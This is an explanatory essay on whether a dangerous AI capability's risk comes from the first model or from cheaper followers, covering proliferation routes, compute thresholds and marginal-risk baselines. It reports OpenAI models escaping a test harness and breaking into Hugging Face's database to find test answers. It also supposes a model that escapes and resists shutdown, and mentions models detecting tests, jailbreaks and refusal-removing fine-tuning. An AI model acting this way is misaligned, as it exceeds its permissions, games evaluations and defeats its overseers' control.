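# Does the danger of an AI capability come from the first model to reach it or from the cheaper models that follow?

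## How a capability spreads from one model to many

A new ability in artificial intelligence (AI) usually appears first in a model that cost a great deal of money to develop. Some months later, other developers have models that can do the same thing, usually for less money, and some of them let anyone download their models. Most of these abilities are harmless, but a few are dangerous. For example, a model that can build a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into it, helps thieves as well as the people who maintain that software.

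People who worry about these abilities disagree about whether to worry about the first model to have them or the cheaper ones that follow. This matters in practice because some laws apply extra requirements only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. More training compute has reliably produced better models, although particular abilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

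A capability level is a specific task that a model can do with a stated reliability, such as building an exploit without human help in half of all attempts. The first model to reach a level, whether or not it is released, is the first instance. Later models that reach it are followers, and the lag is the time between the first instance and a follower. Proliferation is the spread of the capability to more holders.

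A developer can keep a model's weights private and let customers send requests over the internet (a closed model), or publish the weights for anyone to download, change and run (an open-weight model). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places these on a longer scale, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces (APIs), to full publication of weights, code and training data. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer doesn't publish the training code and data.

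Some safeguards against harmful use are in the model's weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others run on the developer's servers, such as input and output filters, identity checks on account holders and monitoring for abuse. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the safeguards that run on the servers.

### Making a model and using one

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, argues for government oversight of the most capable models, partly because using a model is far cheaper than creating one. In 2023, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create. The developer pays once for training, which processes the whole body of training data, while each request only runs the finished model over one conversation. As a result, many more people can afford to misuse a capable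 model than to make one.

The cost of making a leading model has since risen to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Using one can still be cheap, even for difficult work. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone repeating this would pay about the same amount, with no training costs.

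Cheaper models can still be expensive to run, though. Anderljung and colleagues also noted that the most capable models of 2023 rarely ran on consumer machines and tended to need advanced hardware rented from a cloud company.

### From the laboratory to a laptop

If a model can build exploits unaided, that ability at first exists only inside the laboratory that trained it. Employees can use the model, the developer can monitor everything it does and switch it off, and outsiders may not know about the ability. This is probably the safest stage in most ways, but things can still go wrong.

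In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's account in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with their refusals deliberately reduced for the test. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the one piece of software that connected them to the outside, reached the open internet, and got into Hugging Face's production database to look for the test's solutions. They did this without any customer using them. The other danger before a model's launch is that someone steals it.

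Next the developer offers the model to selected users, such as security firms or government testers. It knows who they are and can cut any of them off. The main risk is that one of them passes the model on, which is easy if the developer gave them the weights and much harder if it gave them only an account. Z.AI began the release of GLM-5.3 this way, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and released the full weights last.

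The developer then sells access to the public, and anyone with an account can use the capability within the limits its safeguards set. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do: monitor usage, limit how fast users send requests, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Users find wordings that get around the model's refusals ("jailbreaks"). Some services also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the safety training even though the weights never leave the developer. But the host can respond to these problems, and a fix reaches every user at once.

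Once someone downloads a model's weights, none of the safeguards on that list apply to their copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary on the scale of access at downloadable weights. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. Refusal training is the main safeguard left, and it's weak. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a few harmful examples were enough to undo it, and other work in which the model itself could supply the examples.

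They also sort the people who can now use the model into four groups:

- ordinary users, who change nothing and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model
- well-resourced actors on a par with an AI developer

The way these groups combine matters most. One professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then only have to download.

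Removing hazardous material before training protects against misuse even in downloaded copies of a model, because the model never learns the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that this resists malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. The protection is incomplete, because a user can still look the material up and give it to the model. Openness also has benefits: researchers can inspect the model, hospitals or banks can run it without sending their data to anyone, and developers can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect.

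In the last stage, the capability reaches models that run on modest hardware. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That limit weakens as smaller models improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of the best models within a year or less. General performance doesn't guarantee skill at exploits. But once a model with that skill can run on a home computer, its users no longer need a cloud company, which might have noticed unusual activity, and nobody can monitor or withdraw the model.

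### How the ability gets from one model to the next

A capability does not have to go through these stages in order, and often a different model has it at each stage. It can spread between models by four routes.

The simplest way for a capability to spread is release, where the developer publishes its model's weights. Another is independent replication, where a second developer trains its own model to the same level. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that others commonly matched or beat a newly announced result within one to two years, because many of the best models used simple methods and freely available data. The lag has since become much shorter. By Epoch AI's general measure, open-weight models were about four months behind on average in 2026.

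Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges. That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and judged that this had made the companies' development much faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the claim that one of the six, Z.AI, drew on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

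China rejects the accusations (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026), and Anthropic is not neutral about its competitors. We also can't tell from a count of exchanges how much of a follower's ability came from them. Anthropic also argues that safeguards are unlikely to survive the copying. This seems right at least for the filters and account checks, which stay on its servers.

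Theft would be the fastest route because the thief gets the first model itself, with no lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Anderljung and colleagues collected five early examples of proliferation. The last column of the table matches each to the nearest of the four routes.

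| Original model | What followed | Time | Nearest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (NVIDIA), which generates photorealistic faces | NVIDIA described it in December 2018 and released it openly in February 2019; fake social media accounts with its faces turned up later that year | Immediate | Release |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), which predicts the shapes of proteins | A group of researchers published OpenFold, a similarly capable model, in November 2022 | About 2 years | Replication |
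| GPT-3 (OpenAI), a language model | DeepMind built Gopher, which beat it on many tests | About 7 months | Replication |
| LLaMA (Meta), a language model with weights for approved researchers only | Users posted the weights on several websites | About 1 week | Leak, the nearest thing to theft |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on the outputs of an OpenAI model for under $600 | About 3 months | Distillation |

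These cases are historical and, according to the paper, not necessarily typical or the earliest of their kind. The times also measure different things. Seven months after GPT-3, one more rich laboratory, DeepMind, had a comparable model, Gopher, which it did not announce until December 2021, a year after building it. A week after LLaMA, anyone could get the weights. The Alpaca row is the least certain, because later research suggested that this kind of cheap imitation fails to match the larger model.

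### What people mean by "the first model"

"The first model" to reach a capability can mean at least three things, and people in this debate switch between them. It can mean the first model to exist, which may sit in a laboratory for months before the public hears of it. It can mean the first model to be sold, which is the one that customers and journalists notice. It can also mean the first model that people can use without safeguards. This is often a later open-weight model from another company, although an effective jailbreak or a theft could give people that access sooner.

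Someone can cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the first model is the dangerous one and still agree that criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach. OpenAI's unreleased model was running with reduced refusals before any customer could buy it, so people inside the company could use the capability almost as soon as it existed, while everyone outside still had no access to it.

The same ambiguity affects marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Tse and colleagues count an open-weight model's added risk as minimal if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. But if the ability exists elsewhere only behind a closed model's safeguards, the open-weight model is the first to offer it to criminals without those safeguards. Small additions to risk can also build up over many releases, even when each one looks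 acceptable by itself.

### Why a law based on training compute depends on the answer

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on the developer. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone at 2023 prices. Training compute is attractive as a measure because it is simple and objective, developers know it before training begins, and anyone who can pay for that much can probably pay for safety tests too. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes the view of the industry behind this approach, in which a few companies build the capable models in huge data centres that are hard to hide.

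If most of the danger comes from the first model to reach a capability, a legal threshold based on model size covers roughly the right models. The first model to reach a new level has usually been very large, and the law can apply to it before it is finished.

If most of the danger comes from followers, the compute threshold has a problem that its own proponents recognized in 2023. Methods improve every year, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, and a model below the threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous. The proponents suggested using a formula to lower the threshold over time. Someone could also download a model from below the threshold and train it further, taking the total compute over the threshold after the original developer has lost control of it. Much of what the law can gain is then the time between the first model and the followers the law misses,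 and the value of that time depends on what people do with it. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that if millions of actors rather than a handful could build such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating their use and defending against the harm.

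## Two arguments about where the risk lies

People on both sides of this disagreement can accept the same facts. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most on computing, and to reach careless or malicious people later. They therefore want governments to oversee the biggest developers and prepare for the capabilities to spread. But a regulator with a limited budget still has to decide whether to put more effort into oversight or preparation.

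### The argument for the first model

1. Nobody knows what a new model can do until people test it.

Some skills appear suddenly as developers add training compute. Anderljung and colleagues cite a type of arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they note that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Developers also can't test every possible task, because there are far too many. The developer of the first model that can design a dangerous virus may not think to check for that ability, while the developer of a later model has at least heard that it's possible.

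However, people keep discovering new things a model can do long after its release. Users found that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Tse and colleagues also warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. So the unpleasant surprise could easily come from a follower that many people have already downloaded.

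I think this objection is right about testing, but it also gives developers a reason to test early. A developer can withhold a model if it finds a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, but it can't do much afterwards.

2. The first model arrives before anyone has built defences against it.

When a model first becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw, nobody has fixed the flaws that only it can find. The time before other models catch up, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, is a chance to fix them.

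However, the first model may also be the best tool for building defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In that case, the only people able to attack before the defences are ready would be the people building them.

This is less comforting in biology, because even a very capable model for predicting the shapes of proteins may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model, as Pilz and colleagues point out. But if defences never catch up, people will also be undefended when the later models appear, so the first model is not special in this respect. The premise is strongest for harms that people can defend against with a few months' or years' warning.

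3. A model can do harm by its own conduct.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any customer asking them to. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described reliable control of powerful models as a largely unsolved technical problem. A model that its developer can't control could do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

Later models can also cause harm. There will be more of them, and some will come from less careful developers. The best reply to this is that the first model to cause a harm is the only one that matters unless people can survive that harm and learn from it.

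4. Few developers can build the first model, so governments can regulate them.

Kembery calls the view behind this premise "Big Compute". Regulators would have few companies to watch and could use training compute as an early warning. Computer chips are also physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so governments can find and count them and restrict who gets them.

Not every dangerous model is enormous, though. Pilz and colleagues worry that specialised biological tools could help people develop weapons, and they report that one such tool, the protein predictor AlphaFold, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. They still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models. Anderljung and colleagues would cover specialised models with separate, more targeted rules.

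A bigger problem is that this premise is about where rules can work, which may not be where the danger is. Supporters can reply that unenforceable rules protect nobody, and that the biggest spenders will probably keep reaching new capabilities first because cheaper training helps them too (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues say only that overseeing these companies helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

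### The argument for the followers

1. Each follower gives the capability to more people.

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese researchers, Kyle Chan warns that individuals and small groups may gain abilities that only armed forces and other large state organisations used to have. As more people gain a capability, more of them might misuse it or cause an accident with it.

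However, Chan also notes that anyone can use the leading models for a few hundred dollars. A popular closed model probably has far more users than an obscure one that people have to download and run themselves, so the cheaper models that follow don't always have more users.

The reply is that a closed model's users are subject to its safeguards. Chan expects malicious users to look for the least restricted system in any country, which he calls "safety arbitrage". Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, are less sure that this always happens. A criminal may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, and may find it hard to switch from a familiar closed model to an open one. I expect these obstacles to hold back casual criminals more than determined ones.

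2. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model.

Kembery gives the example of GPT-4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech. People had downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before it was removed from a website, and removing it did not affect the copies they already had.

People can also get around a closed model's safeguards by jailbreaking or stealing the model. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model still needs the hardware to run it.

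Still, a closed model's host can fix a jailbreak, while a downloaded model can become more dangerous over time as people find better ways to use it. Kembery cites a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would, for less than 1% of the cost. A model that passed its safety tests on release might therefore fail them a year later, and its developer would have no control over the copies already downloaded.

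3. The most malicious people are rare, so they get the capability only when many people have it.

Suppose one person in a million would use a model to kill as many strangers as possible. If a developer gives the model to 1,000 people at random, the chance that at least one of them would do this is about 0.1%. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%. The numbers are invented, but for any small proportion, the chance rises as more people get access. Limited access protects us mainly because most people don't want to commit mass murder.

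The weakness in this calculation is that dangerous people aren't a random sample of users. Spies and well-funded criminals would seek out the most capable model, and they could steal it before its release. Anderljung and colleagues expected attempts at theft to become more sophisticated as models became more valuable.

However, a group that can steal a model from a leading AI company can probably do a lot of damage already, so the model may add less to its abilities. A lone attacker has more to gain from the model but usually has to wait until it is easy to get. This argument seems persuasive for individuals and small groups, but much less so for hostile governments.

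4. One developer's restraint doesn't bind the next.

If a company correctly decides that its model is uncontrollable and never deploys it, other developers will still be able to build similar models as costs fall. Pilz and colleagues think this greatly increases the risk that somebody eventually builds one.

People can abuse this premise, because if every developer reasons that someone else will build the dangerous model anyway, nobody holds back. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, compares such a developer to a virus laboratory whose bad security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most of us wouldn't excuse the laboratory because others also had bad security.

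But the premise is a prediction about what other developers will do, and it doesn't excuse any of them. Restraint can still delay the harm, and a few leading developers might agree to stop together. Pilz and colleagues think such a pause would probably work only while few developers have the capability. After that, a pause could require worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing, and they doubt that even these measures would give full control.

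### Three imagined cases

The two arguments are easier to compare when the capability stays the same and only the circumstances change.

#### A locked model that can design a pathogen

A hypothetical company has a model that can design a new pathogen, a microbe that causes disease. The company keeps the model on computers with no internet connection, and only ten employees can use it.

On the view that the danger comes from the cheaper models that follow, the first model poses fairly little risk, because it has only ten users, and the company knows who they are and can switch the model off. Anyone who wanted to use the design would also need the materials and skill to make the microbe, and companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders.

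I mostly agree, but security has to protect more than the model. A thief could copy a single finished design onto a memory stick without needing the weights. There may also be no vaccine for a new pathogen. So the risk is small if the security is good, but a single failure could be terrible. This early period is also the best time for the company to warn the government, because it knows what is coming and few others have the capability yet.

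#### The same ability in a million downloads

If another developer publishes a model with the same ability and people download it a million times, the first company's safeguards no longer matter, even if they never failed.

A million downloads will produce fewer than a million capable users, because many will be repeat downloads or come from people who never get the model running. If only 10,000 people can use it, the chance that they include one of the one-in-a-million killers falls from 63% to about 1%. That is still ten times the chance with 1,000 users, and the model stays available to anyone who learns to use it later.

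Some people who download the models will be working on vaccines and tests, so the spread also helps defenders. But defenders usually have to protect everyone, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If AI favours attackers in biology, this case strongly supports the argument that the danger comes from the cheaper models that follow.

The locked model may still have been important. If it gave governments two years to stockpile treatments and tighten controls on laboratory supplies, the million downloads would be much less dangerous. If the second developer reached the capability by distilling the locked model, that model also helped cause the problem.

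#### A system that acts harmfully with no malicious user

In the last case, a company asks its model to do something ordinary, and the model does something terrible that nobody involved wanted. It might escape onto other computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

The rarity of malicious people no longer protects us, and neither do filters for harmful requests. The risk depends mostly on how likely each model is to behave this way and how many such models people build. If each has an independent chance *p* of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one of *n* models causes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

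One participant in the discussion of *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 80% with one developer, 96% with two and 99.2% with three. Most of the risk therefore comes from the first developer, and the third can claim that it added only about three percentage points.

The result is different when *p* is small. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and a second could double the total. If we extend their example to 100 models, the total reaches about 63%, and the first model accounts for only one percentage point of that. So the first model carries most of the risk if models like it are very dangerous, but the followers do if there are many of them and each is only slightly dangerous.

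The real models wouldn't be independent, though. Developers use similar methods and data, so a fault may be in all of the models or in none. Later developers could also learn what to avoid from a serious but survivable accident. But Williams and colleagues point out that several escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. Nobody knows *p* for any of these models, which is probably why reasonable people disagree so much about this case.

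### Added risk depends on what you compare with

A model's marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some other situation, called the baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk with the model. If the chance of a pathogen attack this year is 0.1% without a new model and 0.3% with it, the absolute risk is 0.3% and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues think this is generally a sensible way to assess a model, partly because differences in risk are easier to estimate than the total risk of a rare disaster. But they list several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

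*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

Here is an invented example:

| What exists | Chance of a pathogen attack in a year |
|---|---|
| No AI that can design pathogens | 0.1% |
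| A closed model that can, with good safeguards | 0.2% |
| The closed model and one open-weight follower | 2.0% |
| The closed model and two open-weight followers | 2.1% |

Compared with the world just before each release, the closed model adds 0.1 points, the first open-weight follower adds 1.8 and the second adds 0.1. The first model without effective safeguards is therefore the one to worry about. An assessor who only asks whether another model already has the skill would conclude that the closed model is the new danger and that both followers add nothing, because this approach treats a skill restricted by safeguards as if it were available to everyone.

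With a pre-AI baseline, the second open-weight follower no longer looks harmless, because if it were the only such model in the world, it would raise the risk by about as much as the first one did. This baseline better shows how dangerous a model is, while a post-AI baseline better shows how much one more release changes the risk.

Loss of control is harder to fit into this scheme because it can't happen without the AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates most risks by starting from a world without language models, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

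Companies choose their baselines inconsistently, and the choice can affect their safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at that time allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's framework had a similar provision.

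A careless follower could therefore lead the first company to weaken its own safeguards, because the company might reason that they no longer achieve much once criminals can use the other model. Williams and colleagues doubt this reasoning, because two models with different strengths can be more useful to a criminal together than either is alone. Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever other models exist. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second bad chatbot reaches people who never used the first.

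Meta's 2025 framework set an especially demanding critical threshold, which a model met only if a particular disaster would not happen without that model. Taken literally, this threshold can apply to the first unguarded model but hardly ever to later ones, since an attacker could use another model instead. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applied the threshold in practice.

The main danger of comparing each model with the latest ones is that small increases add up. In the invented example, 20 more followers that each added 0.1 percentage points would almost double the risk, from 2.1% to 4.1%, yet each developer could truthfully say that its model had added very little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the total could rise this way without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects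 particularly to developers justifying a new open-weight release by comparing it with their last one.

Other industries often limit the total risk instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An airline can't use a competitor's less safe planes as a reason to relax this limit. But Koessler and colleagues don't think estimates of AI risk are reliable enough yet for developers to depend on limits like this. They recommend using such limits to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safety measures.

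### The proliferation paradigm

Kembery's paper, a Cambridge dissertation that he put online in December 2024, makes a broader version of the argument for the followers. He thinks that regulators rely too much on the "Big Compute" picture. He calls his alternative the proliferation paradigm, and it combines five trends:

- smaller models that can do what only large ones could do before
- models that regulators don't know about
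- older models that people improve after training
- training or running models across many scattered computers
- open-weight models

Kembery pictures the risk from AI models as a high water mark. The newest models raise the level, but every model below it can still be dangerous. A two-year-old model that nobody worried about might become a problem when someone publishes a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools. Kembery prefers this image to the usual term for the most advanced models, the "frontier", which suggests that the danger moves forward with them.

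An existing model can become a follower if someone improves it enough to reach the same capability level, so the number of dangerous models can grow even when nobody releases a new one. The first model may also add to that number through distillation, which is part of what Kembery calls a "slipstream" effect.

Kembery claims that proliferation makes capabilities less visible, meaning that it is harder to see who is using them. A closed model's host knows which accounts it serves, but nobody has a record of who is running a downloaded model or what they are doing with it. The model itself is easier to inspect when its weights are open, since anyone can examine it, whereas a closed model may stay secret for months.

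According to Kembery, regulators may also miss the model itself because it falls below a compute threshold, its developer fails to report it properly, or it comes from another country and reaches users through the internet. Only the first reason depends on models becoming cheaper to train, since a large, expensive first model could also go unreported or be built abroad.

His claim about reversibility goes beyond published weights. Nobody can take back a published jailbreak or a more efficient training method either, and Kembery uses the term "capability keys" for information that gets more out of an existing model. Even a closed model's developer can lose some control if a method for using the model dangerously gets out, although the developer can still change the safeguards.

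The claim about reversibility seems very strong to me, and the one about visibility is strong once we separate the model from its users. The rest is less certain. Kembery admitted that scattered computers did not play a significant role in AI when he wrote. Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, offered 85 of the advanced A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might have owned 5,400. He also expected regulation of large training projects to remain useful for the biggest models. His evidence comes from 2024 and much of his argument is a forecast, so it needs checking against what follower models have done since.

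### Where each argument places different harms

The table shows how the two arguments apply to particular harms. It contains only reasoning, not evidence about which models have caused harm. The last column gives the question I think matters most for each harm.

| Kind of harm | If the first model matters most | If the followers matter most | The question that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A thief or insider gets a design before treatments and controls are ready | A rare attacker uses an open-weight model that nobody monitors | Can defences catch up, and how much laboratory skill does an attacker still need? |
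| Hacking | The first model finds flaws that nobody has fixed | Cheap models attack the many people who haven't installed the fixes | How quickly do people install fixes? |
| Fraud and propaganda | The newest model on sale is convincing enough to defeat existing checks | Criminals run cheap models in bulk, without account checks | Do criminals need the best model or just a good enough one? |
| Sexual images and deepfakes | The first realistic image generator surprises people who still trust photographs | Users remove the filters from downloadable generators | How well do the filters on closed generators work? |
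| Accidents among ordinary users, such as bad health advice | A new model reaches many people before anyone notices its faults | Many developers release models with the same faults | How many people use each model, and how closely does anyone watch the results? |
| Harmful conduct with no malicious user | The first capable model causes a disaster, perhaps before its release | Many models each add a small chance of disaster | How likely is each model to do it, and would the same fault affect them all? |

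## Why matching the first model gets cheaper

The argument that the danger comes from later, cheaper models depends on a capability becoming cheaper to reproduce once the first model has it. The cost falls because each year a dollar buys more computation and developers find ways to train an equally good model with less of it. Pilz and colleagues capture both trends in one measure, compute efficiency, which is the performance a developer gets for a given amount spent on training compute.

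In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

The arithmetic that AI chips perform per dollar has doubled about every two years, which means it has grown by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. If better methods also cut the arithmetic needed to match the first model to a third each year, the two effects multiply, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of about 4.2 (1.4 × 3) a year.

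### Why the leader can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers: a company that spends heavily to build the best models, a smaller company, and an individual. Each developer's spending stays the same from year to year. A model gains an ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level.

At first, neither the big company, the smaller company nor the individual can afford to train a model that reaches performance level X. As training gets more efficient, the big company can afford it first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. This fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is called the access effect.

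But the same improvements also let the big company get better performance for the same money, which is the performance effect. By the time the individual has X, the big company has a much better model, perhaps with a new ability that the individual won't be able to afford for years.

If the leader spends *k* times as much as a follower, and costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches capability X with a lag of log *k* / log *g* years. With costs falling 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is about three years behind, and one with a ten-thousandth is more than six years behind. These lags stay the same however cheap training becomes, because every developer benefits equally.

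In reality leaders also raise their spending, which lengthens the wait. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, over 20 times as much as GPT-3. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret. In 2019 OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost no such details about GPT-4. Even so, measured lags are much shorter than three years, partly because followers don't have to rely on their own training budgets and ideas.

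### How long a tenfold fall takes

If a capability takes *C*<sub>0</sub> FLOP to reach today, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

A tenfold fall therefore takes 1 / log<sub>10</sub> *g* years. Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 6. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, got 16 or 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), depending on how he averaged his results.

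| Yearly gain | Estimate | Time for a tenfold fall | What a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP capability takes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 25 months | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | About 15 months | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 16× | MIRI, median | About 10 months | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted mean | About 7 months | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |

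At the 2023 price of roughly $100 million for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the amounts of compute in the last column would cost from about $11 million down to less than $30,000. Spending $11 million would take a company, but many individuals could afford $30,000.

The 3× estimate comes from a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of weights and amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treated each year's better methods as if they made the model and its data larger, and fitted the yearly growth to models from 2012 to 2023. They covered only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

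To produce the 6× estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues had to compare models that had taken different tests. They used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a single number for capability and each test a number for difficulty. They then estimated how much capability rises with compute among models from the same family, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Scher points out that this step relied on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. The estimates from different families ranged from 2× to 50×.

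Scher used a simpler method. He took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how fast the minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year. A mean that gave more weight to the scores he trusted more was about 60-fold a year.

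The 60× estimate depends heavily on one score, at which the line fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Leaving out that score lowers the weighted mean to about 25×. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* also suspected that newer models do well partly because developers train them for the tests. Scher's own best guess is only 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

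Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve through better methods at a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute, and it can be faster because followers can learn from that model. Scher measured catch-up progress and included distilled models, while Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude them.

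Catch-up is the better measure of how fast a dangerous capability spreads, so 3× is probably too slow. Even Scher's critic agreed. Scher guessed that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take a twentieth of the original compute, and the critic guessed about a thirteenth. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who helped write both the 3× and 6× estimates now guesses about 10× once post-training is included, with a range of 2× to 50×. For followers, 10× to 20× seems a reasonable guess, but the estimates are too uncertain to plan around a precise number.

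### What followers learn from the leader

Distillation can save a follower years of waiting. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In ordinary training, the text supplies only one right answer at each point. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model supplies its whole list of probabilities, and the developer adjusts the "student" model until its list is similar. After "She poured the tea into the", the teacher might give "cup" 70%, "pot" 10% and "sink" 2%. The student learns from one sentence how plausible each word is, which would otherwise take many sentences.

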